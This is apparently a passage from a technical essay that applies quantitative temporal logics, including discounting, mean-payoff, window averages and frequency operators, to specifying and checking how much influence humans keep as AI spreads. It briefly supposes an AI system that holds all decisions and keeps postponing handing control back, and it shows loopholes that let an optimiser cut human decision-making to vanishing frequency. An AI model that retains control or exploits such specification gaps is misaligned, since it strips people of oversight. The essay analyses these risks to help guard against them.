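| λ = 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.812 | 0.4 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.882 | 0.4 |

This formula penalizes a permanent decline however slow it is, because the score is never higher than the level at which influence ends up. The short dip lowers the score a little because it lasts two steps, and a longer dip would lower it more. Two permanent losses that end at the same level still get the same score, and the score reflects only the worst lapse. But of the discounted formulas here, this one fits the problem best.

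Almagor and colleagues use the same structure for a disk whose bits flip at random, where the score depends on the time between repairs. With a yes-or-no predicate, this structure can also detect recoveries that take longer and longer. Suppose h reaches 0.6 only at steps 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Every lapse ends, so the history satisfies the ordinary formula G F(h ≥ 0.6). But the waits grow without limit, so G F_λ (h ≥ 0.6) has the value 0. No finite automaton recognises exactly the histories whose value is above 0.

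### From a threshold to a finite automaton

A discounted formula can have infinitely many values, so it isn't obvious that an algorithm could check it. What makes it possible is asking whether the value meets a threshold. G_λ h is at least 0.7 for λ = 0.99 if, at every step,

h(t) ≥ 1 − 0.3/0.99^t

This is a floor that sinks over time. It starts at 0.7, falls to 0.50 by step 50 and to 0.33 by step 80, and from step 120 onwards there is no floor. A finite automaton can check it by counting to 120. The sudden drop fails at step 50, while the slow decline passes because it stays above the floor.

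The general method of Almagor and colleagues takes a model with finitely many states, a formula φ and a threshold v, and decides whether every history of the model scores at least v:

1. The algorithm searches for a counterexample, a history on which ¬φ is greater than 1 − v.
2. It builds an automaton whose states are claims such as "ψ > 0.3", where ψ is part of the formula.
3. Each operator has a rule for passing its claim on. "¬ψ > c" becomes "ψ < 1 − c". "φ₁ U_λ φ₂ > c" holds if φ₂ > c now, or if φ₁ > c now and "φ₁ U_λ φ₂ > c/λ" holds at the next step.
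4. Each step of waiting therefore divides the required value by λ. Once it reaches 1, no history can exceed it, and the claim is false. This leaves finitely many claims. A required value of 0 would never grow, so the algorithm replaces "greater than 0" with an ordinary LTL formula.
5. The algorithm runs the automaton alongside the model. If the automaton accepts any history, it accepts one that consists of a finite beginning and a loop repeated for ever. That history is a genuine counterexample.

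The automaton may give wrong answers on histories that never settle into a loop, such as the one with recoveries at the square numbers, but step 5 needs only a looping history.

Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, call the point beyond which nothing can change the answer the *event horizon*. The horizon makes it possible to find the answer with a finite automaton, but it also makes "discounted always" miss distant losses. The formula G F_λ h can be checked with a finite automaton and still detect distant losses, because its horizon restarts at every step. With λ = 0.99, the formula scores at least 0.5 only if influence that falls below 0.5 returns to 0.9 within 58 steps, or to a lower level sooner. The outer "always" applies this requirement at every step, however late.

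### The cost of checking

Ordinary LTL model checking needs memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, which puts it in the complexity class PSPACE. The automaton can be exponentially large, but the algorithm generates states as needed instead of storing them all.

*Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) shows that, under exponential discounting, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the input but no faster, as in ordinary LTL. The bound follows from the number of waiting steps before a claim becomes impossible, which is roughly the logarithm of the required value divided by the logarithm of λ. Going from λ = 0.99 to 0.999 makes this number about ten times larger while adding only one digit to the formula.

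Two details could still have invalidated the bound. First, the automaton may have to track several claims at once, and a naive construction would need a state for every set of claims. Many claims are redundant, since "ψ < 0.2" already implies "ψ < 0.5", so the construction keeps only the strongest. Second, repeated division by λ can produce required values with exponentially many digits. Almagor and colleagues store the sequence of operations instead of the digits, such as "start with 0.3, divide by 0.99 eighty times, subtract from 1". A known algorithm can compare the result with 1 in polynomial memory. Memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of states in the model, which matters because models of an economy would be large.

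The method tests the worst score against a given threshold, but Almagor and colleagues leave open how to compute that score exactly. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the score approximates it to any desired precision. Ten tests narrow the interval to a width of about 0.001.

### Why averaging breaks the method

Almagor and colleagues prove that adding an operator for the average of two formulas makes model checking undecidable, even with a single discounting function. Such an operator would be a natural way to combine scores for different sectors, for example G_λ h₁ for the economy and G_λ h₂ for politics.

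The proof uses programs with two counters, each holding a whole number. A command can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line or test whether a counter is 0. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a program halts with both counters at 0. A trace can represent a run of the program as a series of blocks. Each block contains the number of the current line, one x for every unit in the first counter, one y for every unit in the second, and a separator. LTL can check that the lines follow in the right order but not that the counters are right, because that requires comparing stretches of x's or y's that can be any length.

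Discounting turns a length into a number. At the start of a stretch of i x's, the formula "x until not x", discounted by λ, has the value λ^i. If the next block should contain the same number of x's but contains j of them, we can average λ^i with 1 − λ^j, and 1 − λ^i with λ^j. The smaller average is

½ − |λ^i − λ^j|/2

which equals ½ only if i = j. With λ = 0.5, comparing three x's with four gives 0.469. From such comparisons, Almagor and colleagues build a formula that can reach ½ only on a correct run that halts with both counters at 0. An algorithm that could tell whether any trace reaches ½ would therefore decide whether the program halts in this way.

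Averaging without discounting does not cause this problem, and neither does multiplying a discounted formula by a constant. The result applies to the logic as a whole, so many individual formulas that contain averages may still be easy to check.

### Near-optimal plans

The undecidability proof depends on telling ½ apart from values just below it, which an approximate answer doesn't require. Nakagawa and Hasuo search a model for a path whose score is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible one. An optimal path may not exist, as when waiting longer always improves the score slightly. The margin creates an event horizon, beyond which events cannot change the score by more than ε. Their algorithm works even with averages, or with any other operator that is continuous and never lowers the result when its inputs rise. The prototype results suggest that the search takes substantially more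 computation with such operators.

Averages let a planner trade one goal against another, such as getting some benefit soon while putting off a harm. For AI policy, the formula might average F_λ (benefit) with G_λ h. Take λ = 0.99 and two plans:

| Plan | Benefit arrives | Influence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | step 20 | 0.9 for ever | 0.859 |
| Fast | step 10 | 0.9 until step 229, then 0 for ever | 0.902 |

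An optimiser would choose the fast plan, giving up all human influence from step 230 onwards to get the benefit ten steps sooner. The fault would lie in the specification, not the optimiser. Replacing G_λ h with G F_λ h reduces the fast plan's influence term to 0. The plan still gets full credit for its early benefit, but its score falls to about 0.45. The cautious plan stays at 0.859, so the ranking reverses.

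### Comparing a history with AI to one without

All the formulas so far apply to one history at a time, so they can't separate the influence people lose because of AI from the influence they would have lost anyway. HyperLTL extends LTL with formulas that refer to several traces at once, using "for all traces π" (∀π) and "there is a trace π" (∃π). *Reasoning about Quality in Hyperproperties* (Graepler, Monmege and Talbot, 2025) gives these formulas values between 0 and 1. "For all" takes the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the values over traces, and "there is" takes the supremum (least upper bound). The paper's examples come from computer security. One requires that two runs that start with the same public information never differ in what is publicly visible, since a difference could reveal a secret.

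They define two logics. The first adds functions that combine or compare values, and could compare influence with and without AI:

∀π ∀π′ (ai_π ∧ ¬ai_π′ ∧ G same(π, π′)) → G f(h_π, h_π′)

Here "ai" marks the histories in which people adopt AI, and "same" means that both histories have the same outside events, such as wars and harvests, at the current step. The function f(x, y) is the smaller of 1 and 1 + x − y. The formula's value is 1 minus the largest amount by which influence with AI falls short of influence without it.

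If π is the slow decline and π′ the steady path, the pair scores 0.5. If influence would have fallen evenly from 0.9 to 0.6 over the same 100 steps without AI, the pair scores 0.8. A slow decline still lowers the score, because the formula doesn't discount and the comparison history doesn't adjust to the losses. If the formula used an existential quantifier over comparable histories without AI, a single history in which people lost just as much influence for other reasons would be enough for a perfect score.

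Exact model checking is decidable for this logic, but it can require an enormous amount of computation. The amount can grow as a tower of exponentials, which gets taller each time a formula switches between "for all" and "there is". The formula above never switches, so it avoids this growth. Building the model is harder, because it has to generate believable histories without AI for a world that has already adopted it.

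The second logic adds discounting but not the comparison functions, and Graepler and colleagues do not combine the two. If h has finitely many levels, one can still write "influence with AI falls short by at most 0.1" as a yes-or-no predicate and put G_λ in front of it. The score then depends on when the gap between the two histories first exceeds 0.1. Against the steady path with λ = 0.99, the slow decline scores 0.190, because its gap passes 0.1 at step 21, while the sudden drop and the short dip both score 0.395. Here, unusually, discounting makes the slow decline look worst, because its gap is the first to pass 0.1. A slower decline would pass 0.1 later and score better, however much influence people eventually lost.

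Graepler and colleagues defend discounting by arguing that attackers are less likely to wait a long time for a leak. That is a good reason in security, but influence can be lost without an attacker waiting for it. For the full discounted logic, they can decide threshold questions approximately, with a guaranteed answer whenever the value is at least ε from the threshold. Exact answers are available for some kinds of formula, including the discounted comparison above, where every quantifier is "for all" and the question is whether the value is at least v. They leave open whether an algorithm can answer exactly for every formula.

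## Mean-payoff objectives: average influence in the long run

For any fixed λ, a slow enough decline in influence hardly lowers the discounted sum. A mean-payoff objective removes the discounting and depends on how the average influence over the first n steps behaves as n grows without limit. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) motivates this objective with a solar plant that makes hydrogen. The plant can stop at night or for cleaning, and even a long unproductive start may not matter if it leads to higher output later. A long period of low human influence is harder to accept, because the people who live through it may not be the ones who benefit later. The applications to h are again illustrations.

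### Lower and upper limits

Let A(n) = (h(0) + h(1) + … + h(n − 1))/n. If A(n) settles on a number, that number is the mean payoff. It may never settle, as Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, point out. Suppose influence is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, with every block twice as long as the last:

| Steps so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
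|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average influence | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 |

After the blocks of length 1, 4, …, 4^j, influence has been 1 for (4^(j+1) − 1)/3 steps. The last of these blocks ends after 2·4^j − 1 steps, so the average at the end of each such block tends to 2/3 as j grows. The next block of zeros ends after 4^(j+1) − 1 steps, where the average is exactly 1/3. The average therefore swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

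The lower limit (lim inf) is the highest level that the average eventually stays above, and the upper limit (lim sup) is the highest level that it keeps returning to, in both cases within any margin, however small. Here they are 1/3 and 2/3. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) uses the lower limit, while Dorfman and Zwick use the upper one.

A cautious requirement on influence should use the lower limit. Under the upper limit, the doubling history would meet a target of 0.6, although its average keeps falling back to 1/3 and its stretches without any influence keep getting longer. If the requirement bounds the loss 1 − h from above, the cautious choice is the upper limit, because high values of loss are bad. Najib handles such bounds on costs by negating the cost and bounding the lower limit of the negated cost from below.

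The choice matters even more with several signals. Velner (2011), in *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression*, considers models in which every state can be reached from every other. If each of several upper-limit targets is achievable separately, a single history can achieve them all by alternating between them in longer and longer blocks. Suppose people always have full influence over either the economy or politics and none over the other. If the length of each block relative to everything before it grows without bound, both upper limits are 1, as if people always had full influence over both, while both lower limits are 0. No schedule can raise both lower limits above 0.5, because the two averages always add up to 1.

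### Prefix-independence

Mean payoff is prefix-independent, which means that changing or removing any finite prefix does not affect it. Changing the first k values of h changes their sum by at most k, since each value lies between 0 and 1, so A(n) changes by at most k/n. Removing the first k steps replaces at most k of the n values in the average, so the same bound applies. As n grows, k/n tends to 0, so neither limit changes.

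| Average influence | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 101 steps | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.888 | 0.648 |
| First 1,000 steps | 0.900 | 0.425 | 0.899 | 0.425 |
| Mean payoff | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If a history settles at some level, its mean payoff is that level, however slowly it gets there. This is an advantage over the earlier measures. The straight-line decline that stayed within the limit of 0.05 per 20 steps has a mean payoff of 0.1. The decline of 0.0001 per step, which scored 0.9 under "discounted always" even with λ = 0.999, has a mean payoff of 0.

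The drawback of mean payoff is that it ignores the speed and timing of losses, and any loss that people eventually reverse. If people have no influence for a million steps and 0.9 afterwards, the score is 0.9. Lapses can even recur forever without lowering the score, if they become rare enough. If the k-th lapse to zero lasts k steps and is followed by k² steps at 0.9, the lapses get longer without limit, but their share of the total time tends to 0, so the mean payoff is still 0.9.

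### Discounting with λ close to 1

The normalised discounted sum of the slow decline is

S = 0.9 − 0.005 · (λ + λ² + … + λ¹⁰⁰)

which gives the earlier scores of 0.806, 0.586 and 0.424 for λ = 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. As λ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 100 and S approaches 0.4, the mean payoff.

This convergence holds for every history whose average converges. If the average doesn't converge, the discounted sum may not either, though as λ approaches 1 it eventually stays within any given margin of the range between the average's lower and upper limits. For the doubling history, the discounted sum keeps moving between about 0.497 and 0.503, so anyone who tried a few values of λ would probably report 0.5 and miss that the average repeatedly falls to 1/3.

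How close λ must be to 1 depends on the history. If a history enters a repeating cycle, and n is the number of steps before the cycle plus the number in one round of it, the discounted sum differs from the mean payoff by at most n(1 − λ). To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 when n is a million, λ must be at least 0.99999999.

In a finite model, a discount factor λ below 1 can always be set close enough to 1 to select a policy that is also optimal for mean payoff. Suppose a government can follow the slow decline or hold influence at 0.5 forever. Mean payoff favours the constant 0.5. The discounted sum favours the slow decline up to about λ = 0.9954 and the constant 0.5 above that. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) shows how to compute a safe discount factor for any finite game, including games with random steps. A policy that is optimal at that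 factor is also optimal for every factor closer to 1 and for mean payoff. However, the factor may have to be exponentially close to 1, even with one random state and a single decision-maker.

### Finding the worst long-run average in a model

Suppose a model has finitely many states, each with its own level of influence, and we want the lowest mean payoff of any history it allows. Every long path through the model consists of cycles plus a few leftover steps, so the lowest mean payoff is the lowest average influence on any reachable cycle. Dorfman and Zwick note that finding such a cycle takes polynomial time.

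For example, let influence be 0.9 in normal times and 0.3 under an emergency government. If every emergency must end after one step, the worst cycle alternates between the two states and has a mean payoff of 0.6. If the government can renew its powers, the worst cycle stays in the emergency state and the mean payoff falls to 0.3. Comparing the two cases shows that the renewal clause is the problem, and doesn't require choosing a time horizon.

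If an opponent makes some of the choices, the problem becomes a mean-payoff game. For decades, nobody had a polynomial algorithm for these games. Lu and colleagues give one that runs in polynomial time when the number of random states is fixed. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives an algorithm for any number of random states, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

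### Averages over bounded windows

The main repair limits how long people have to wait for a good average. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, start with a threshold c and a maximum length ℓ. At every step a window opens, and it closes as soon as the average since it opened is at least c. They define four requirements:

- *Direct fixed window:* every window closes within ℓ steps.
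- *Fixed window:* from some step onwards, every window closes within ℓ steps.
- *Direct bounded window:* some ℓ exists for which the direct fixed requirement holds.
- *Bounded window:* some ℓ exists for which the fixed requirement holds.

A window may close at any length up to ℓ, so a larger ℓ always makes the requirement easier to meet. A checker needs to follow only one window at a time, because when that window closes, every window that opened after it has closed too. If a window opens at step i and first closes at step j, the average from i to any step in between is below c, so the steps from there to j must average more than c.

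All four requirements imply a mean payoff of at least c. Once a requirement takes effect, we can cut the history into consecutive windows that each average at least c, with fewer than ℓ steps left over at any time, and the effect of those steps on the average vanishes as the history gets longer. The converse is false. The doubling history has a lower limit of 1/3, but a window that opens at the start of a block of zeros can't close until the block ends. Because these blocks have no maximum length, the history fails all four requirements for any threshold above 0. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, gives this reason for using windows: a history can meet a long-run target and still contain arbitrarily long bad stretches.

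With c = 0.5, the short dip passes the direct fixed requirement for ℓ = 3, because 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 average exactly 0.5. The slow decline fails all four versions because the window that opens at step 81 never closes. The sudden drop also fails all four, because the window that opens at step 50 never closes.

Windows can also produce a number. *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) scores a starting point by the best average over any window of up to ℓ steps. If we take the lowest such score over all starting points, we get the highest threshold at which a history passes the direct fixed requirement:

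| | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest window score, ℓ = 20 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| Mean payoff | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The window requirement changes nothing for the slow decline, because when influence never rises, the best window is always a single step and the requirement is just a floor on influence. Windows help with the temporary losses that mean payoff accepts, but only the direct versions with a fixed ℓ help with all of them. The versions that apply "from some step onwards" are prefix-independent, so they still accept a million steps without influence. A direct bounded window also accepts them, since ℓ can be a few million.

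Under the direct fixed requirement, deeper losses of influence have to be shorter. With c = 0.5 and ℓ = 20, people who start at 0.9 can lose all influence for at most 8 steps, or fall to 0.4 for at most 16, provided that they then return to 0.9. Past surpluses don't offset later losses. A thousand steps at 0.9 followed by 800 at 0 average 0.5, but they violate the requirement because the window that opens with the first zero contains only zeros. Direct windows are therefore better suited to influence than a running average.

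### The cost of checking windows

Chatterjee and colleagues study windows in games, where an opponent makes some of the choices. For a fixed ℓ, their algorithm finds the states from which a player can close a window within ℓ steps, discards the rest and repeats the search on the remaining states. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and in ℓ. The bounded version, where ℓ is not given, is at least as hard to solve as a mean-payoff game.

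They also show that a player who can guarantee a mean payoff strictly above the threshold can guarantee bounded windows, and they calculate a sufficient window length. For a model with 100 states, a threshold of 0.5 and influence in multiples of 0.005, that length is 990,099 steps, or more than 82,000 years if a step is a month. People would therefore be unwise to rely on this bound instead of choosing ℓ themselves.

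The problem is much harder with several signals. With fixed windows on both economic and political influence, solving it can take exponential time, and with bounded windows on several signals, the running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials. Anyone who wants a separate signal for each sector should therefore fix the window length in advance.

Gaba's recent work combines a weaker guarantee that must hold whatever happens with a stronger one that must hold with high probability. Suppose a government can keep influence at 0.5, or attempt a reform that would raise it to 0.8 permanently. Each failed attempt lowers influence to 0.2 for two steps. Suppose also that the fixed-window requirement with ℓ = 2 must hold at 0.5 for certain and at 0.8 with high probability. If the government gives up after N failures, the certain guarantee still holds, because the requirement allows a finite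 number of lapses. A large enough N brings the chance of success as close to 1 as we like. To reach probability 1, however, the government must never give up, and then the certain guarantee is violated in the history where every attempt fails. Gaba shows that checking such combinations is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than checking either guarantee alone.

### Does the infinite average matter to anyone?

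Mean payoff has the advantage of needing neither a horizon nor a preference for the near future. It also gives the same score no matter when people compute it, whereas a discounted score for the slow decline changes between step 0 and step 100. The gradual disempowerment thesis is mainly about losses that people can't reverse, and such losses lower the mean payoff however slowly or quickly they happen.

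The argument against a mean-payoff score is that it ignores every finite beginning of a history, and each person's life falls within one. For the same reason, no finite record can determine the score. Ten thousand years of influence at 0.9 followed by permanent powerlessness scores 0, while ten thousand years of powerlessness followed by influence at 0.9 forever scores 0.9. Most people would want a requirement to give those first ten thousand years some weight.

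Mean payoff also gives no reason to act soon. Suppose an AI system makes all decisions, leaving people with no influence, but can restore h to 0.9 at any time by handing control back. Handing it back at step 100 scores 0.9, and so does handing it back at step 100,000. At every step, the system can wait one more step without lowering the best score still available, but if it always waits, the score is 0. Discounting prevents this because each step of delay lowers the best score still available.

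If humanity has the same chance of extinction at every step, however small, for reasons unrelated to the policy, and h is 0 after extinction, then the mean payoff is 0 with probability 1 under every policy. The objective then can't distinguish a policy that preserves human influence from one that gives it away at once, though a discounted sum still can.

These objections seem decisive against using mean payoff alone, but it works reasonably well as a second requirement. Suppose the direct fixed window objective requires an average of 0.5 within 20 steps, and the lower mean payoff must be at least 0.6. The steady path and the short dip meet both requirements, while the two permanent losses meet neither. A history that falls to 0.55 and stays there meets the window requirement but not the mean-payoff requirement. Using both therefore lets people tolerate that level during a bad decade without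 accepting it permanently.

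## Sums, averages and frequencies inside temporal formulas

Mean payoff doesn't depend on any finite beginning of a history, so it can't express a requirement about the next century. A running sum or average starts at step 0 and has a value at every step. Boker and colleagues add both to temporal formulas as the assertions Sum(v) ≥ c and Avg(v) ≥ c. Sum(v) is the total of a variable v through the current step, and Avg(v) is that total divided by the number of steps so far. Each assertion is true or false at each step, so G, F and U apply to it as they do to h ≥ 0.5. The formulas about h are again illustrations.

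### A running average and a loss budget

The formula G(Avg(h) ≥ 0.8) means that average influence so far never falls below 0.8. The formula G(Sum(s) ≤ 5), where s is how far h lies below 0.9, expresses the earlier loss budget with a limit of 5 instead of 10.

| | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(Avg(h) ≥ 0.8) | holds | fails at step 41 | holds | fails at step 62 |
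| G(Sum(s) ≤ 5) | holds | fails at step 45 | holds | fails at step 60 |

Both formulas reject the two permanent losses and accept the history with a short dip that recovers. That history passes by a wide margin, since its running average never falls below 0.877 and its total shortfall is 1.2.

For the running average, Avg(h) ≥ 0.8 is equivalent to Sum(h − 0.8) ≥ 0, so each step at 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum and each step at 0.4 subtracts 0.4. In the sudden drop, the sum has reached 5 when influence falls at step 50. Twelve steps at 0.4 reduce it to 0.2, and the thirteenth, at step 62, makes it negative, so the average falls below 0.8.

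The running average and the budget both detect slow declines. If influence falls in a straight line from step 0, the running average is always halfway between 0.9 and the current level, so it drops below 0.8 just as h drops below 0.7, whatever the speed. The budget runs out at a higher h when the decline is slower. At a loss of 0.0001 per step, the running average fails at step 2,001, while the budget runs out at step 316, when h is still 0.868.

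In a running average, high influence offsets later losses however long ago it occurred. After 1,000 steps at 0.9, influence can stay at 0.4 for 250 steps before the running average fails. The loss budget would run out on the eleventh of those steps. But because the budget never refills, a fifth short dip would break it even if the dips came centuries apart. A constant influence of 0.89 would also break it, at step 500. A loss budget therefore suits a fixed period better than an unlimited future.

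Boker and colleagues also allow a formula to count only the steps at which the history so far matches a given pattern. For example, the average wait between a request and its grant is the number of steps spent waiting divided by the number of requests. The same construction gives the average length of emergency rule so far. It can't restart the total after each election, though, because whether a step counts depends only on the history up to that step.

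### Which formulas an algorithm can check

LTL describes one history at a time. Branching-time logics also have operators for the paths that a model allows from a given point, with A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". AG φ means that φ holds at every step of every path, and EF φ means that some path leads to a step where φ holds. These operators suit the subject well. AG EF(h ≥ 0.8) means that people can always still get back to 0.8, whatever has happened so far, which no LTL formula can express. A sum can limit what the recovery costs:

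AG(Sum(s) ≤ 5 → EF(h ≥ 0.8 ∧ Sum(s) ≤ 10))

As long as the total shortfall is at most 5, people must be able to return to 0.8 without the total exceeding 10.

Boker and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable for formulas that combine sums and averages with AG, EF and the corresponding "next" operators, AX and EX. A total doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so for the proof it is enough to know how often a path uses each transition. If the path uses transition i xᵢ times, and each use adds vᵢ, the total is the sum of all vᵢxᵢ. Further conditions ensure that the counts belong to a connected path, for instance that the path enters every state between its first and last as often as it leaves it. Model checking then becomes a question about whole numbers and addition, and Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide all such questions.

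Suppose an emergency lowers influence from 0.9 to 0.3 for one step, and the constitution requires at least five normal steps before each emergency. After a normal steps and b emergencies, the total surplus over 0.8 is 0.1a − 0.5b. Since a ≥ 5b, this is never negative, so AG(Avg(h) ≥ 0.8) holds. In general, the calculation can take triply exponential time, and Boker and colleagues prove a lower bound that leaves little room for improvement. The method also fails if a formula compares two of the pattern-based averages, for example the average length of emergencies under two kinds of government, because such comparisons can express multiplication, and no algorithm can decide every statement that combines addition and multiplication.

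LTL with running sums is undecidable. The proof uses the same two-counter programs as the one about discounting and averages, whose halting problem is undecidable. Each state of the model stands for a line of the program, and two running sums stand for the counters. The model can't read its own sums. At a line such as "if x = 0, go to line 5, otherwise go to line 2", it simply offers both branches, one labelled "x is zero" and the other "x is positive". A path may take either, and the formula checks the choice:

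G(every label agrees with the sums, and the program has not halted)

Some path satisfies this formula exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm for the logic would solve the halting problem. This argument doesn't work with AG and EF, because it requires checking the sums at every step of a single path. EF checks them only at the end of a path, and AG checks them on every path, including those that took a wrong branch.

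Despite the undecidability result, both requirements in the table can be checked on a finite model by searching for a path that overdraws the account or exceeds the budget, which is a shortest-path problem. The undecidability proof also needs two totals, and Boker and colleagues leave open whether the problem becomes decidable with only one numeric variable.

### Limit averages in LTL

LTL remains decidable if the assertions concern the average over the whole infinite history, such as LimInfAvg(h) ≥ 0.6, where LimInfAvg is the lower mean payoff. Boker and colleagues explain that such an assertion is prefix-independent, so it has the same truth value at every step. An algorithm can therefore try each combination of truth values, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula and a list of conditions on long-run averages. The algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, runs it alongside the model,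 and looks for a group of states, each reachable from all the others, in which a path can meet those conditions.

The path must also visit an accepting state of the automaton infinitely often, and these detours might change the averages. The path therefore makes them only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is rare enough to leave the averages unchanged.

The same trick creates a loophole in specifications. Let d be true when people make the decision at a step, and let a be 1 when an AI system makes it and 0 otherwise. The formula G F d ∧ LimInfAvg(a) ≥ 1 requires people to decide infinitely often and AI systems to decide almost always. A history in which people decide only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies both parts, so requiring people to decide infinitely often guarantees very little human involvement.

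### Average-LTL

Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel (2014), in *Averaging in LTL*, make the formula's value itself an average. Their logic, average-LTL, gives every formula a value between 0 and 1 and adds two operators to LTL. The long-run average G̃ φ is the lower mean payoff of φ. The average-until φ Ũ ψ replaces the minimum in the ordinary "until" with an average:

φ Ũ ψ = the largest value, over all steps i, of min(ψ at step i, average of φ over the steps before i)

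At i = 0 there are no earlier steps, so only ψ counts. One of their examples is a factory schedule, where "load Ũ stop" is the average share of machines in use until all the jobs are finished.

Suppose a review takes place at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on forever. The average-until can then measure influence before a review (h Ũ review) or the loss of influence before a review (¬h Ũ review, where ¬h has the value 1 − h).

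| | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h Ũ review | 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ¬h Ũ review | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The upper row is nearly useless because the operator returns the value from the most favorable review, which for the slow decline is the one at step 10. When the formula describes the loss, the operator returns the value from the least favorable review, and the ranking makes sense. Bouyer and colleagues define a model's value as the highest value on any of its histories, so here too the formula should describe the loss.

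In the slow decline, the average loss approaches 0.6 as the reviews continue but never reaches it. Unreached limits like this make the logic hard to analyse, and Bouyer and colleagues found that they had led to mistakes in earlier proofs by others.

They prove that no algorithm can compute the value of every formula, and they too encode runs of two-counter programs as blocks of symbols. The formula checks that a counter has kept its value from one block to the next by averaging over both blocks together. If the blocks have m and n symbols, their shares of the total are m/(m + n) and n/(m + n), and the smaller share is ½ only if m = n. For blocks of 3 and 4 symbols, the smaller share is 3/7, or about 0.43.

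The problem remains undecidable even if approximate answers are allowed. Bouyer and colleagues construct a formula whose value is strictly between ½ and ¾ on a correct run that halts, and at most ½ on all others. An algorithm that could tell whether any history has a value within ⅛ of ⅝ would therefore decide whether the program halts. Discounting made approximate answers possible because events beyond some horizon hardly mattered, but with average-until a much later review can still determine the value.

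Simple formulas are still manageable. On a finite model, the value of ¬h Ũ review is the highest average loss on any path to a review, and standard graph algorithms can find it.

### Frequency LTL

Frequency LTL, a related logic, keeps yes-or-no verdicts but relaxes "until". The formula φ U^≥r ψ holds if ψ is true at some step and φ was true in at least a fraction r of the steps before it. In *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*, Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020) restate the definition and repair their 2012 proof that satisfiability (whether any history satisfies a given formula) is undecidable.

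With the same reviews as before, consider

¬((h < 0.5) U^≥0.1 review)

This means that at every review, influence has been below 0.5 for less than a tenth of the steps so far. The short dip satisfies the formula because, at the step 60 review, influence has been below 0.5 for 2 of 60 steps. The sudden drop fails at that review, with 10 out of 60, and the slow decline fails at step 90, with 9 out of 90.

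The mistake in the original proof is easy to make when writing such specifications. To force equal numbers of x's and y's before a separator, the proof required x's to make up at least half of the symbols until a separator, and y's to do the same. But the two conditions can refer to different separators. The sequence

x x y | y y |

satisfies both, since x's make up two thirds of the symbols before the first separator and y's make up half of those before the second. The first block nevertheless has two x's and only one y. In the corrected proof, the conditions all refer to the same point near the end of the run, and Bollig and colleagues then argue backwards, block by block. In a policy setting, "people mostly controlled the economy until a review, and mostly controlled the courts until a review" has the same ambiguity.

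Much weaker logics are undecidable too. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) studies a logic over finite histories that has only "eventually", the ordinary connectives and an operator for "at least half of the earlier steps". No algorithm can decide satisfiability or model checking for this logic. The operator can express "exactly half", so a formula can enforce strict alternation without a "next" operator. Suppose w must hold at a step if and only if it held at exactly half of the earlier steps. Then w holds at step 0, fails at step 1, holds at step 2 and so on. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn recover decidability by restricting the use of negation with the percentage operators.

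### Frequencies in probabilistic models

*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) leaves out the frequency version of "until" and keeps only a frequency version of "always". The formula G^p φ holds if, in the long run, φ is true at a fraction of at least p of the steps. If that fraction doesn't converge, its lower limit must be at least p. For Markov chains, where chance alone determines the next state, computing the probability that such a formula holds is no harder than for ordinary LTL.

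A finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it spends a fixed share of its time in each state of that group. The algorithm weights the probability of φ from each state by that state's share and compares the total with p.

Suppose that an emergency begins with probability 0.1 after each normal step and ends with probability 0.5 after each emergency step. In the long run, five sixths of the steps are normal. If influence h is 0.9 at normal steps and 0.3 at emergency steps, G^0.9 (h ≥ 0.5) has probability 0, because 5/6 is less than 0.9. The weaker condition "h is at least 0.5 at this step or the next" always holds at a normal step and holds with probability 0.5 at an emergency step. Its long-run frequency is 5/6 + 1/12, or about 0.92, so G^0.9 applied to this condition has probability 1.

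Markov decision processes, where a controller also makes choices, are harder. Forejt and Krčál describe a service that must shut down for maintenance infinitely often and yet answer requests with frequency 1. The controller has to schedule maintenance more and more rarely, which takes unlimited memory. A controller could also schedule human decisions more and more rarely, which is the earlier loophole. The formula G^0.3 d closes it by requiring that people make at least 30 per cent of the decisions in the long run.

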